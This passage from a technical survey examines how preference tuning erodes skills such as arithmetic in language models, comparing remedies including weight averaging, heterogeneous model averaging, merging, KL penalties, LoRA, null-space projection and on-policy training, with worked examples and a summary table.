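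Reading comprehension was an exception, where replay beat averaging on a combined score from SQuAD and DROP. DROP requires some arithmetic, so the study's closest evidence on arithmetic favours replay, though the combined score does not show whether the advantage came from DROP.

### How averaging works

Averaging scales down the change that tuning made, as partial adaptation does, but it starts from the weights just before preference tuning, $\theta_0$, instead of the pretrained ones. If $\theta$ stands for the tuned weights, the averaged model has the weights

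$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta-\theta_0),$$

so $\alpha$ is the share of the change that the model keeps. If tuning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.80, then $\alpha=0.2$ gives $0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.80=0.56$.

A simple model suggests why this can undo much of the damage to arithmetic while keeping most of the reward gain. Suppose the original weights are at a minimum of the loss on arithmetic. Near a minimum, a loss grows with the square of the distance, so keeping a share $\alpha$ of the change in weights keeps only $\alpha^2$ of the damage. Suppose also that the reward follows a similar curve with its peak at the tuned weights. Then $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the reward gain remains.

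| $\alpha$ | Example weight | Reward gain kept | Arithmetic damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

Real networks need not follow such smooth curves. Lin and colleagues found a better trade-off than this model predicts, reporting that $\alpha=0.2$ reduced the tax without hurting alignment. They suggest this happens because the two models rely on partly different features of the text. An averaged model can use both sets, so it is less likely to fail when one feature misleads it. They derived this result for a simplified classifier, where averaging helps most when the two tasks are similar and does nothing when they are unrelated.

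### A separate ratio for each part of the network

Early layers of a network tend to represent basic features, such as word meanings, that many tasks share, so by the same argument averaging should help most in those layers. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the test scores.

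They then developed heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each block its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{HMA}}=(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}+\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]},\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=\alpha.$$

With three blocks and an average of 0.2, the ratios might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A weight that tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.80 would become 0.59 in the first block, 0.56 in the second and 0.53 in the third. The researchers searched for the ratios that made about 2,000 high-reward answers from the tuned model most likely. HMA consistently beat a single ratio. Six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

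HMA also worked on larger models. With $\alpha=0.2$, it raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-tuned version of Mistral-7B, from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. Its chat win rate rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, a gain of about ten prompts out of 805, which could be due to chance. The results for a Gemma-based Zephyr were similar.

HMA needs no examples of the skills it is meant to protect. When the researchers instead used AdaMerging, an existing method, to choose the ratios that gave the best reading comprehension, it did little for common sense. Choosing ratios to maximise a GSM8K score could likewise do little for other skills.

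### Later work on merging

Merging means combining the weights of several models. Later researchers have merged models at other points in training. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) addressed supervised fine-tuning, where scores on knowledge and reasoning tests tend to fall late in training. They suspected biases in the data, so they split the data into portions, trained a model on each and merged the results. They report that this worked better than more sophisticated methods of selecting data or restraining training. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) moves merging into the preference stage, where it shapes the updates during training instead of correcting the finished model.

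*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tests merging the pretrained and released chat versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. The two versions differ by all the training done after pretraining, not only preference tuning. One of the five benchmarks is MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, but the paper relies mainly on MMLU-Pro, GPQA (a science test) and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

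For both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best merge scored more than four points above the chat model on MMLU-Pro. The 12-billion-parameter merge also beat the pretrained model, which had scored 42.4 against the chat model's 39.8. The gains were marginal in small models. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, the best merge of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.0, compared with 46.5 for the pretrained model and 50.7 for the chat model.

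The merged models were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But toxic output increased as Hu and colleagues moved the weights back towards the pretrained model. A developer who merges to recover arithmetic therefore also has to repeat the safety tests.

Some developers now combine merging with mixing. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes DPO on 233,804 pairs that covered mathematics, coding and safety as well as general instructions. The developers then merged the base, SFT and DPO models with equal weight to limit catastrophic forgetting. Because they used both remedies, we could not tell which one had preserved arithmetic if the final model did well at it.

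*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) studies the trade-off involved in making a chat model more helpful, honest and harmless at once. The paper distinguishes this problem from the loss of abilities learned in pretraining, so it does not directly compare data mixing and model merging as remedies for that loss.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty limits how much the model changes during training, whereas averaging reverses part of the change afterward. Lin and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. Stronger penalties partly reduced the forgetting, but averaging preserved more skill at the same reward. OpenAI had earlier found that a stronger KL penalty also worked less well than mixing in pretraining text.

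*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this weakness. The expected loss of performance on an old task has an upper bound that depends on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on text from that task. This supports the earlier point that a penalty measured on chat prompts does little to protect arithmetic.

LoRA restricts the form of the change by freezing a weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then at rank 16 $B$ and $A$ have 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. This restriction can be too tight. Lin and colleagues needed rank 512 for reasonable alignment when they applied LoRA only to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, but rank 16 was enough when they also applied it to the attention blocks.

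LoRA restricts weight changes to low rank, but they can still be large. With LoRA, GSM8K scores held steady in the warmth experiments but fell in most of the models trained on psychology experiments.

A third approach lets the weights move only in directions that old skills do not use. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it to safety training. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that a layer receives on general tasks, and let the columns of $\hat U$ span the directions that those inputs leave unused, so that $\hat U^\top K=0$. The method replaces the gradient $G$ with $G\hat U\hat U^\top$. A step of size $\eta$ then gives

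$$(W-\eta\,G\hat U\hat U^\top)K=WK,$$

and the layer responds to the general inputs exactly as before.

If a layer has two inputs and arithmetic prompts activate only the first, then $K=(1,0)^\top$, and projection changes a gradient of $(0.3,0.4)$ to $(0,0.4)$. The weight on the first input stays the same, while the layer can still learn from the second. The paper proves that the projected update still improves the safety objective, at least for small steps.

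The guarantee covers only the inputs in $K$. If those inputs include no word problems, the projection may allow changes in the directions that word problems use. Real inputs also probably activate almost every direction slightly, so the method has to ignore some weak activity. SAVeR² used a different kind of projection, but simpler reinforcement learning preserved mathematics almost as well.

### Training on the model's own answers

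That result suggests that changing the source of the training answers could also help. In on-policy training, as in SAVeR², the model learns from its own newly generated answers, so each update mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers it might already give.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy training with SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They taught the model mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, either by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or by SFT on correct answers from stronger models. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged. SFT lowered them as performance on the new task improved, and the trade-off was steepest when the new task was mathematics.

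The researchers looked for a measure that would predict the forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the average divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

This measure averages over the original model's answers, not the trained model's as in the usual KL penalty, so it grows when the trained model stops giving answers that used to be common.

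Suppose the original model gives a terse correct answer to the bakery problem with probability 0.6, a friendly correct one with 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.2. Rewarding correctness might change these to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps the balance between the two styles nearly the same. SFT on friendly solutions might give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.43 after rewarding correctness and 2.74 after SFT.

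In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. This weaker relationship may be one reason LoRA is an unreliable safeguard. On the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When the researchers trained the image network on fixed labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help by keeping the model close to where it started, rather than through some other property of reinforcement learning.

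One of the study's experiments applied SimPO, a preference loss, to fixed pairs of correct and incorrect chemistry answers from other models, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning. Whether the answers came from the model being trained mattered more than whether the training included rejected answers. Because mathematics was a new task rather than an old skill, the study does not measure how well any of these methods preserves arithmetic.

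Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) did include mathematics among the old skills in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop across MATH, two safety tests and the two tasks the model wasn't trained on. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

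| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

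Reinforcement learning (RL) caused far less damage in every row, often with a larger gain on the new task. When the new task was IFEval or MMLU, each drop was an average over five tests, two of them mathematical. The average also includes safety, which fine-tuning easily erodes, so it could fall even if arithmetic held steady.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama on IFEval. It mattered more how recently the model had written the answers it was trained on. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the model had written its correct answers before training, but little or none when it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. This may help explain why Llama-3-Instruct declined after DPO on its own answers, which Meng and colleagues had generated only once.

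Training on fresh answers does not always prevent these losses, though. Lin and colleagues' rejection sampling used new answers in every round, and OpenLLaMA still lost reading and translation ability. InstructGPT also learned from its own answers and lost skills. In both cases the rewards came from a preference model, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rewarded correctness in their reinforcement learning. A correctness reward provides no signal to change the model once all its answers are right, but a preference model can nearly always score one answer above another, so it may keep pushing the model away from its starting point.

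### How well drift predicts forgetting

Later tests cast doubt on whether divergence on the new task predicts forgetting reliably enough for a developer to monitor it during chat tuning and stop before arithmetic declines. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared divergence with declines on IFEval and MATH in two models. Divergence correlated moderately with forgetting on both tests for one training dataset, but the correlation was often negative for the other. Each correlation was based on only six runs, so neither result is firm.

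Theoretical work goes further than this evidence. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that divergence and forgetting are linked, and derives from this that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does not need that assumption. It represents old and new abilities as two clusters of probability and proves that the ideal solution under an objective like reinforcement learning's keeps the old cluster's full share. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with two clusters, but when the starting model had only one, the objective corresponding to SFT caused less forgetting. The protection therefore depends on the model already keeping its old and new behaviour separate, and nobody has shown that a chat model separates arithmetic from conversation in this way.

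### The remedies side by side

The table includes remedies from earlier sections. "Computing" means the cost beyond ordinary preference tuning.

| Remedy | Data needed | Computing | Evidence on arithmetic | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | Old text, demonstrations or checked maths problems | Grows with the mixture; doubled InstructGPT's training time | Recovered about three quarters of InstructGPT's loss on DROP with worked examples | Recovered little on DROP without examples; can lower chat scores |
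| Averaging weights | None, but needs the weights from before tuning | Almost none | No dedicated test by Lin and colleagues; MATH among the tests of Hu and colleagues | More toxic output near the pretrained weights; little gain in small models |
| Lower learning rate | None | Trial runs to find the rate | Cut SimPO's GSM8K loss on Llama 3 from 21.1 points to 1.5 | Smaller chat gain |
| Stronger KL penalty | None beyond the preference prompts | Little if the method already uses a reference model | Did not fully restore InstructGPT's DROP score | Lowers reward; weak on skills missing from the prompts |
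| Low-rank adapters | None | Less than full training | GSM8K held in the warmth experiments | Smallest Qwentaur model lost 25 points on GSM8K |
| Projected updates | Usually samples of the skills to protect | Extra calculations during training | MATH-500 held under SAVeR², but nearly as well without projection | Little protection for skills outside the samples |
| Fresh answers from the model | Prompts and a reward | New answers throughout training | Averages that included MATH barely fell in most tests by Chen and colleagues | Skills still fell under preference rewards |
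| Likelihood term | None | Almost none | Raised SimPO's GSM8K score from 55.65 to 64.06 | RRHF left Mistral at 4.78; smaller chat gain |
| Selecting pairs | A large preference dataset | Scoring the pairs, then fewer updates | BALIGN kept GSM8K within a point of its starting score | Selective DPO cost Mistral 26 points |
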